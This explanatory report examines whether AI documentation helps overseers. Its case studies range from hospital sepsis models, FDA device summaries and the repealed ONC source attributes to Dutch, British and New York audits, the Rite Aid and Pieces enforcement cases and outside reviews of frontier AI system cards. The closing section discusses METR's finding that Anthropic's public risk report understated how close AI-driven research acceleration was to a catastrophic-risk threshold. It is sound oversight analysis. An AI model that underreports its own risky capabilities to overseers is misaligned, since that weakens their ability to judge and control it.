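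The shortfall is less serious than it sounds, because few readers could use 220 items and the documents did well on the ones that many guidelines request. But Lu and colleagues found gaps in more important areas, where at least half of the documentation could have included more about reliability, including external validation, and about fairness. A hospital choosing a sepsis model would have wanted external validation results above nearly everything else, because they are the best indication of how accurate the model would be on the hospital's own patients.

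Like the counts of model cards, the 39% measures only completeness. It doesn't show whether a brief includes the outcome definition, the timing and the rate of sepsis, and even a brief that is 90% complete could omit all three.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model has done better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four large US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The model still produced many alerts, most of them false. As the formula above implies, a model can rank patients very well and still produce many false alarms if the condition is rare.

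The improvement is probably real, but its size is less certain than a comparison of 0.63 with 0.82 suggests. The tests took place in different hospitals, and a choice about timing alone moved the first version's score from 0.63 to 0.80. The four systems also differed considerably. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally, and adds that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so.

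Ross reported that Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. This is sensible, but the vendor's brief then describes a different model from the one in use, and only the hospital can report the accuracy of the version its doctors see. Readers can use an entry for the model version to check whether any of the other numbers apply.

### Public summaries and recalls of FDA-cleared devices

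The FDA reviews AI software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that checks brain scans for bleeding. Most of these products enter the market because the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical study. The public can read a summary for each product.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on a 17-point scale that covered such things as the data, the clinical study and the results. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half reported no performance measure. After the FDA published guidance on good practice in 2021, the average rose by 0.88 points.

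A buyer who has only the summary therefore often has no accuracy figure to compare with later results, which makes a check like Wong and colleagues' less precise. Makers have an incentive to keep the public summary short because competitors read it too. FDA reviewers see a much longer file, so the score doesn't show what the agency knew, and a low score could go with either a thorough or a superficial review.

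In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected devices for which the researchers found no clinical validation.

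The study can't show that requiring makers to report validation would prevent recalls. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may sell more units to more hospitals, whose staff then find more faults. If these companies also tend to report less validation, recalls and missing validation will be correlated even if validation doesn't prevent recalls.

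An invented example that roughly reproduces the two figures on companies shows how large this effect can be. In this example, 10% of public companies' devices and 1% of other companies' devices are recalled, whether or not the maker reported any validation.

| Devices (invented numbers) | No validation reported | Validation reported |
|---|---|---|
| Public companies: 500 devices, 10% recalled | 400 devices, 40 recalled | 100 devices, 10 recalled |
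| Other companies: 450 devices, 1% recalled | 180 devices, 1.8 recalled | 270 devices, 2.7 recalled |
| All companies | 41.8 of 580 (7.2%) | 12.7 of 370 (3.4%) |

The recall rate is twice as high for devices with no reported validation, even though the example assumes that validation has no effect. Comparing devices within each kind of company would remove this misleading difference. Others would remain, because a complicated scanner with an AI feature can fail in many ways unrelated to the AI, and because older devices have had more time to be recalled.

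A recall also means that someone detected a fault, so a maker that monitors its products carefully will look worse in these data than one that doesn't. Even if validation does prevent faults, the benefit would come from running the study rather than from reporting it in the summary. A maker that never ran a study could satisfy a reporting rule by writing "none", though buyers could at least use that information to choose another product.

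### The 31 source attributes

The United States briefly required something close to a model card for hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and nearly all ordinary acute care hospitals use it. HHS (2023) announced a rule, HTI-1, that added predictive tools to the certification programme, and said the required information about them was for clinical users.

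Since January 2025, a developer whose certified software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) groups them into nine categories:

- details of the tool and its output
- purpose
- uses that the developer cautions against
- the data and other inputs used in development
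- the process for ensuring fairness
- external validation
- measures of performance
- continuing maintenance
- the schedule for updates

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that the attributes also covered who paid for the tool. The developer had to both describe the tool and manage its risks.

As written, the list includes most of what a buyer of the first sepsis model lacked, but it was introduced several years after Wong and colleagues' study. In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the attributes, and on 26 October 2026 it issued a final rule, HTI-5, removing them. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office, gives 28 December 2026 as the date on which most of the rule takes effect. The requirement will have lasted just under two years, which is too short for anyone to see what effect it had.

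*ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that HTI-5, a broad deregulatory measure, removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34. It kept many of those but still dropped the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer face federal checks on how they monitor models whose accuracy drifts over time.

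In the opening of its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for what their customers need, and that lower barriers will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. On the attributes in particular, Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

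ONC's proposal, printed in the Federal Register (2025), had put the point about readers more strongly. It stated that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to use the information, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. ONC also objected that technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar tools without having to publish anything. It relayed developers' complaints about having to support predictive tools that use any item in a federal data standard, even the type of a patient's phone number. That complaint is fair, but it concerns the software around the model, not whether anybody should read about the model's accuracy.

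The $1.55 billion savings figure in the headlines is the present value of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. It covers the whole rule, so it is not an estimate of what the model cards cost.

### Who was supposed to read them

Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, by a large majority, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that ONC had looked at the wrong readers, and that a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams are the ones who need the attributes. TechTarget reported that WEDI, an industry group for health data exchange, also opposed changing the requirement but supported ONC's aim of reducing burdens.

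The commenters have a good point about the evidence. Suppose a committee reads a card once, before the hospital buys a tool that goes on to produce 7,000 alerts a year. The card could decide the purchase even if doctors never open it when they get an alert. But doctors might also never open a card that the committee had ignored, so a low rate of opening at the bedside doesn't show whether the card is useful or just a formality. It does count against the rule's original promise, which was about clinicians.

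The proposal's remark about administrators goes further, and pointing to other readers doesn't fully answer it. But the remark is based only on a lack of public evidence, and hospitals have little reason to publish that a purchasing committee consulted a document. A stronger objection is that ONC had run the programme for less than a year when it made the argument, and could have asked hospitals.

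In August 2022, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into how hospitals handle racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and knew little about how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether that reduced bias. The California Department of Justice concluded that hospitals need the cards, and that ONC should improve them if providers find them hard to use.

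These answers support the view that hospitals want information, but they are less reassuring about what hospitals would do with it. A hospital that accepts a vendor's assurance without checking may well accept a vendor's card the same way, and a card can be false. The letter mentions the Texas settlement with a hospital AI vendor over its accuracy claims. It also cites an opinion survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies that promotes model cards. About 90% of some 150 responses from its members rated transparency as important.

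The letter is more persuasive about disclosing a tool's inputs. Federal law requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar factors as inputs. A hospital can't do that unless somebody discloses the inputs, which weakens ONC's argument that this discrimination rule made the attributes unnecessary. The FDA's review of medical devices is also only a partial substitute, since it doesn't cover many of the tools inside record systems.

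A 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association gives some idea of how many hospitals could use the attributes to check their models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated a model for bias.

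ONC's own analysis of the following year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), reports higher figures. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after it went into use. The two analyses may differ in how they counted hospitals that check only some of their models, so the difference between 61% and 82% isn't reliable evidence of improvement over the year.

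If most hospitals that use models test them locally, then most have somebody who could understand a model card, contrary to the idea that nobody there has the technical background. But a hospital with its own results depends less on the vendor's, and might catch a bad sepsis model without a card. The attributes would matter most to hospitals that don't test. In the 2023 figures, 39% of hospitals using models had not checked their accuracy locally, which is about a quarter of all hospitals (0.65 × 0.39 = 0.25). The vendor's documents may have been their only evidence of accuracy.

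Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those in larger systems, were more likely to evaluate models locally. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. Big hospital systems can insist on this, but small rural hospitals, which are also the least likely to have tested the model themselves, probably can't.

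Hospitals reported their own practices in the surveys, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study like the one in Michigan to a glance at a dashboard. They also answered before the attributes became compulsory in January 2025, so the surveys can't show whether the rule changed what they did.

Nobody appears to have counted the defects that hospitals found through the source attributes. ONC pointed out that no published research showed the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate AI. California's reply gives examples of biased algorithms, but none that a source attribute exposed. Researchers found the care-management bias and the sepsis model's missed cases by comparing predictions with patients' records. ONC was therefore right that the benefit was unproven, but it had no measurement showing that the attributes were useless.

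The Regulatory Review proposed keeping the attributes in machine-readable form as one layer of continuous monitoring. A hospital's computer could then compare the vendor's stated sensitivity with the hospital's own figure every month, without anyone having to open a card. That would have addressed ONC's objection about busy clinicians and produced a count of discrepancies, which neither side had.

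Records of later performance can help overseers even when there is no vendor's figure to compare them with. Nonalgorithmic describes documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit about a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. Some of these approvals are to be expected, because a cautious system should pass doubtful cases to a person. But a hospital or regulator that sees the 58% can ask the vendor why clinicians approved so many of these requests when the AI did not. The figure comes from a log of decisions, which no model card would have contained.

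## Audits, inspections and enforcement cases

Public auditors and regulators can often obtain records that no published card contains, such as contracts with suppliers, lists of who can change a system, and dated risk assessments. Their reports sometimes let readers trace a fault to the record that revealed it. In other cases, nobody had written down the relevant fact, so investigators had to go to the software, its logs or the people it affected.

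### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks how the Dutch central government spends money and runs its operations. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The auditors chose systems that affected many people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so this proportion is not an estimate for the government as a whole.

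The full report in Dutch is the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), which carries the Court's Dutch name. The auditors scored 12 main elements:

- Governance: responsibilities, weighing of risks, outsourcing, monitoring
- Model and data: bias in the model, bias in the data
- Privacy: a privacy impact assessment, collecting no more data than necessary, a privacy policy
- IT: control of access, control of changes (including logs), backups

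An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any one of these, so it could fail without ever having produced a wrong decision.

| What the algorithm helps to do | Privacy impact assessment | Result | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send traffic fines to the right address | Yes | Pass | |
| Judge medical fitness to drive | Yes | Pass | |
| Flag welfare payments for checking | Yes | Pass | |
| Award housing benefit | Yes | Fail | Weak IT controls |
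| Assess state pension applications | Yes | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Assess claims for COVID-19 business support | Yes | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Find out whether a migrant is already registered | Yes | Fail | Outsourced without recorded controls |
| Check the quality of passport photographs | No | Fail | Agency could not check its supplier's software |
| Predict where and when crime will occur | No | Fail | No check for bias |

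Checking only whether a privacy impact assessment existed would have missed four of the six algorithms that failed, because those four had one. All three algorithms that passed had one too. Both algorithms without an assessment failed, though this is partly circular because a missing assessment counted against them.

The most widespread fault, found in six organisations, was that they could not tell whether only the right staff could access the algorithm and its data, or change the algorithm. The Court had reported similar weaknesses in government IT for years, and they have little to do with AI. Model card templates don't usually include a field for listing the people with access, but an auditor who compares such a list with the staff who need access can find a defect without understanding the model.

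The passport photograph system shows how a bad contract can stop an agency from overseeing its own software. The agency had outsourced the system's development and management, and the contract had no clear terms about the algorithm. As a result, the agency did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still did its job. The auditors learned this from the contract and the agency's answers, but could not establish whether the software rejected some groups' photographs more often. Someone could test that without the supplier's documents by running photographs of people from different groups through the system.

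The auditors had the same difficulty with bias elsewhere. Most of the organisations had never checked for it, so the Court could not rule it out. The police system learned from historical crime data, which may reflect where officers had looked hardest for crime. A description of the data was enough to raise that concern, but not to measure the effect.

A list of variables can be very informative if the reader also knows what they are for, because the same variable can signal a problem in one system and be legally required in another. The Dutch benefits department once used nationality in a model that selected claims for manual review, which the data protection authority found discriminatory. The Court had initially selected that model for its audit, but the department had already stopped using it. In the housing benefit system, officials need to know whether an applicant is a Dutch national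 or has a residence permit, because the law requires one or the other.

The police had also collected nationality data, which was a privacy fault because the calculations did not use it. To see this, an auditor needs both the list of data collected and the list of the model's inputs.

The auditors also found agencies that took the absence of error messages as proof that the software had processed every record. Comparing the number of records that went in with the number that came out would test this, but the agencies did not always do so.

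The agencies gave the Court's auditors unusually good access by letting them inspect the models, and the Court reported that it could usually explain in outline how the models worked. Even so, most of the faults it found concerned contracts, access controls and missing tests.

In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the minister disputed the police's failing score on the privacy assessment. The Court had applied the General Data Protection Regulation rather than police data law. The police had begun using the system before police data law required such assessments, and later concluded that the system did not meet the conditions that trigger one. The police may therefore not have broken any law by not doing the assessment, but this doesn't address the more serious criticism that nobody had checked the predictions for bias.

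### British audits of hiring software

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. For *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), ICO auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed technical and privacy staff. They found several documents that did not match what a company did.

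| Record | What it stated | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Published privacy information | The company keeps candidates' profiles for one year | The year restarted whenever a profile changed, so the company kept most of them indefinitely |
| Contract with recruiters | The company only handles data on recruiters' behalf | It had built its database before those recruiters became clients |
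| Privacy impact assessments | The risks of each part of a tool | Nobody had reviewed them since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool |
| Two privacy policies | Each sent candidates to the other for details | Candidates did not get enough information from either |

The retention entry is particularly useful to auditors because it gives a number they can check against the database. But a reader who had only the policy would have had no reason to doubt it, and the auditors had to find out when the year began. A better entry would state which event starts the year, just as a description of a scientific model is more useful if it gives the order of the steps.

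Dates also helped auditors, by showing that some companies had written their privacy assessments after launch or just before the audit. Other companies had left theirs undated. An assessment written for an inspection is ceremonial, since it could not have influenced the design. It may still do some good later, and one company told the ICO that the audit had made it consider gaps in its assessments.

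An external organisation had tested one company's search tool for bias, but only on artificial data, so the company could truthfully have claimed an outside bias test. The company also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and other details, and let recruiters filter people in or out by those guesses. Nobody could have learned about the filter from the test result, so the auditors had to look at what the product let recruiters do.

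The ICO made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Acceptance does not show that they fixed the faults, although the ICO followed up with companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had started work. The companies had consented to the audits, and others with more to hide may have declined. The ICO does not name the audited companies or say how many there were, so readers cannot calculate how many faults it found per company.

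The ICO's description of its methods doesn't mention running the tools on test cases. If a company had recorded the same false accuracy figure in all its documents, the auditors could easily have missed it. The auditors did learn that one company had launched its tool without a formal accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random".

### New York's published bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results online and notify applicants.

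The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to examine the process for possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but does not ban tools with a low ratio.

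The ratio is easy to compare with a threshold, but it depends heavily on which people the auditor counts and how. New York's rules let employers that use the same tool share an audit that pools their data. The British auditors also found companies measuring bias with guesses about people's gender and ethnicity. The table shows how either practice could hide the problem in the example above. It assumes that there are equal numbers of men and women, and that wrong guesses are equally common in both groups and unrelated to who gets selected.

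| Invented case | Reported rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One employer, with every applicant's gender correct | 50% and 30% | 0.60 |
| The same data pooled with those of an equally large employer that selects half of each group | 50% and 40% | 0.80 |
| The first employer alone, but 30% of the gender guesses are wrong | 44% and 36% | 0.82 |

An audit report that gives only the ratio would look acceptable in the last two cases. To notice the problem, a reader would need to know where the data came from, how many employers contributed, and whether applicants had stated their own gender.

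Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for both documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Nearly all the reports listed impact ratios above 0.8.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the low numbers do not show that the other employers broke it. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether the rules cover it. An employer that posts nothing may have no tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or may be hiding a bad result. Researchers can therefore count only the employers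 that complied, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty.

This discretion also makes the published results misleading as a group. In an invented example, 1,000 employers audit their tools, and 600 get a ratio above 0.8 while 400 do not. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second post their results, the public sees 60 good reports and four bad ones. About 94% of published audits would look fine, although 40% of the tools had failed the rule of thumb. Employers do have a reason to withhold bad results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not posting results at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. A low published ratio could help someone bring such a case.

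New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how well the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's audit of December 2025 called enforcement "ineffective". The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of bias audits among its findings. (Their firm sells such audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

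*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT services company, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff flagged at least 17. Even if some of the 17 have innocent explanations, the gap is large enough to suggest that the reader's skill and effort mattered a great deal. Publishing more reports would not have helped the city, which missed most of the problems in the reports it did review.

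Relying on complaints was also a serious weakness, because the city received only two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score. The city could reduce the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses scoring software and, if it considers the software exempt, why. An inspector could then compare the declaration with the employer's purchase records and treat a missing audit as a reason to investigate.

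### Rotterdam's model and training data

Journalists found faults in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model by running it. The model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, which officials considered when deciding whom to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, spent two years seeking the training data, model file and code of such a system, and made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam was unusually open, partly because officials sent the reporters key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*).

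According to an account on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that some of its data risked producing biased results and that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED then rebuilt the system and found that it did discriminate by ethnicity and gender, and that it was inaccurate.

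A list of the model's variables is enough to raise the first kind of concern. The variables included the languages people spoke, their relationships and their mental health history, and a reader can guess that language will stand in for ethnicity. But the list doesn't show whether speaking little Dutch raises or lowers a person's score, or by how much. A model with hundreds of variables may also combine them in ways nobody would guess.

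With the model file, a tester can answer those questions directly. The tester scores an invented person, changes one characteristic, such as the language entry, and scores the person again. Any difference in the score comes from that change. This method can mislead when characteristics normally go together, since changing one alone may create a person unlike anyone in the city. A tester can use the training data to check which combinations occur, whom officials had investigated, and whether the model was trained on a fair sample of recipients.

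The journalists could not have requested a fairness report instead, because none existed. Lighthouse Reports writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. An empty fairness section would have been accurate in both cases, and an overseer could have seen from it which test to run first.

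### Missing tests at Rite Aid

A regulator can treat a missing test as a defect in itself. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to warn staff about people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct.

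The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested nor asked about the accuracy of its facial recognition technology before using it, and that one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. That clause could have warned any buyer who read it that the supplier did not guarantee the system's results. According to the complaint, Rite Aid also had no procedure for tracking how often the system was wrong, so it had no error rate for the FTC to dispute.

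The investigators could still use the system's alerts. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single person's image, or about 180 a day, in over 130 stores as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. It was clear from this pattern, even without an accuracy report, that most of those matches were false. The company could have noticed this itself by sorting the alerts by image and location.

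The harm also became known through the people the system misidentified. Staff followed, searched or accused customers after false matches. In one of the FTC's examples, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

The case also concerned a duty to keep records. Rite Aid was already under a 2010 data security order, and the FTC alleged that it had assessed many suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents. An empty web page in New York might mean that an employer had no tool to audit, but Rite Aid's missing records could not be explained that way, because the FTC could establish that the company had suppliers and that the order required it to check them.

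Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition but settled, so they were never tested at trial. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

### A published error rate in Texas

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and could have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the rate was accurate.

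Such a precise claim is far easier to challenge than to support. Suppose that p is the true rate of severe errors and that errors occur independently. The chance of finding none in n summaries is

P(no errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, a company must check about 300,000 summaries and find none, using reviewers who can reliably recognise such errors. If the rate were exactly one in 100,000, a sample of that size would contain no severe errors only about 5% of the time. A hospital can challenge the figure with far fewer summaries. If it checks 1,000 chosen at random and finds one severe error, the advertised rate would produce at least one in a sample of that size only about 1% of the time. Two severe errors would be almost impossible to reconcile with the claim.

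The hospital and the company must also agree on what "severe" means. If the company counts only errors that would have injured a patient, and the hospital counts every invented diagnosis, both could honestly report error rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain the definition and the method of calculation whenever it advertises such a figure, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Although the dispute was over a single figure, Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data it used in training, what the product is for, and its known limitations, which is much of what a model card contains.

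The settlement included no fine, and the attorney general published no corrected error rate, so nobody outside the case can tell how far the advertised rate was from the truth. The case still shows that a regulator can act on one specific claim. A vaguer claim, such as "Our summaries are highly reliable," would have given the attorney general much less to investigate.

### The access and tools that auditors lack

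Most auditors have less access than the Dutch Court of Audit or the FTC. In New York, employers usually rent their hiring tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or internal software. The city can regulate local employers but has little power over a vendor elsewhere. The auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the results, but often can't find out why a ratio is low.

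Interviews with auditors suggest that better measuring software would solve only part of this problem. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2025), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined 435 auditing tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate a model, but they found much less support for the work before and after the evaluation, such as discovering who is being harmed and getting someone to act on the findings.

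Calculating the impact ratio is easy once someone has the data, and so is sorting Rite Aid's alerts by location, but Lighthouse Reports needed two years and more than 100 requests to get a model it could test. Like the experiment with a hidden objective, these interviews and cases don't measure how many more faults an auditor would find with full access. They do suggest that an item in a document is most valuable to an outside auditor when it identifies something to request. An auditor who knows a model's version number, a supplier's name or the location of a test log can make a specific request, which an official will find harder to refuse than a general one.

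### Failures that leave no case report

Investigators publish cases in which they found something. There is usually no report when an inspector believes a well-written file and misses a serious fault, or reads 50 accurate files and learns nothing from them. So the published cases can show that a contract or a list of variables has helped someone, but not how often such records help or how often they reassure a reader who should have kept looking.

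These cases cover only systems that somebody managed to examine. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the Dutch audit office later counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5%, or roughly 22, appeared in the official register of algorithms. Rotterdam had already stopped using its model when the journalists published their findings, which may be one reason it was willing to share so much, whereas cities that still depended on similar models had more to lose from sharing.

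Published cases may also make documents seem more useful for detecting problems than they were. A complaint from an employee or a customer can start an investigation, and the regulator may then cite a missing test because it is easier to prove than the harm. The FTC's complaint doesn't show what first made officials suspicious, so investigators may have looked for the missing records only after hearing about false accusations.

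New York's Comptroller came closest to measuring failures that go unnoticed, because a second team reviewed what the city had already reviewed. Other regulators could do the same with a random sample of the files they have cleared. If the second team also tested the systems directly, it could count both the faults the first team overlooked and those no reader could have found in the file.

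## Outside reviews of frontier AI system cards and risk reports

The Dutch auditors and the FTC could demand records, but outsiders who check the most capable AI models usually work by invitation, and the developer may have a say in what they publish. These reviewers therefore depend more on what developers choose to write down, although laws in Europe and California now set a minimum for what they must document.

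### What the law requires

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for regulators, give downstream developers the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the required documents, only the training data summary has to be public.

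California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the public more information. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

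### Items in recent system cards

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, includes an outside assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, drafted the assessment. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

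These details affect how much weight the assessment deserves. If Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's conclusion could be wrong too. A reader who knew only that METR had assessed the model would probably assume, wrongly, that METR had run most of the tests.

| Document | Notable item | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 system card | METR's assessment, with the evidence and terms of access | The scores that Anthropic supplied |
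| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | An estimate that AI speeds up research by at least 1.5 times | Anthropic's internal records |
| GPT-5.3-Codex system card (OpenAI) | A "High" rating for cybersecurity capability | OpenAI's framework, which is public |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | An argument in numbered claims, with a list of limitations | For the reasoning, only the report; for the facts, internal records |

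The speed-up estimate comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on METR's later work. It is the most specific item in the table and one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

### A speed-up of almost two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic said AI assistance was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported on the day of publication.

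The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) describes two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

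In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Chan and Huamani (2026) quoted this remark in their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

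METR could compare the private version of the report with the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

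A short calculation shows how much the public wording left out. Suppose that the central estimate is m, and that the true value has a 95% chance of lying within a factor of 1.3 of it in either direction. If the error follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, then

P(true value > 2) = 1 − Φ(ln(2/m) / σ), with σ = ln(1.3) / 1.96 ≈ 0.134

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For m = 1.97 the chance is about 45%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and m should be 1.8, the chance is still about 22%. The factor of 1.3 is invented, but any realistic uncertainty gives a similar result. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is a fair summary of the central estimate and a poor summary of the chance that Anthropic had crossed the line.

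Besides the report, Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. METR did not ask for or get access to the unreleased models. Most of its team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

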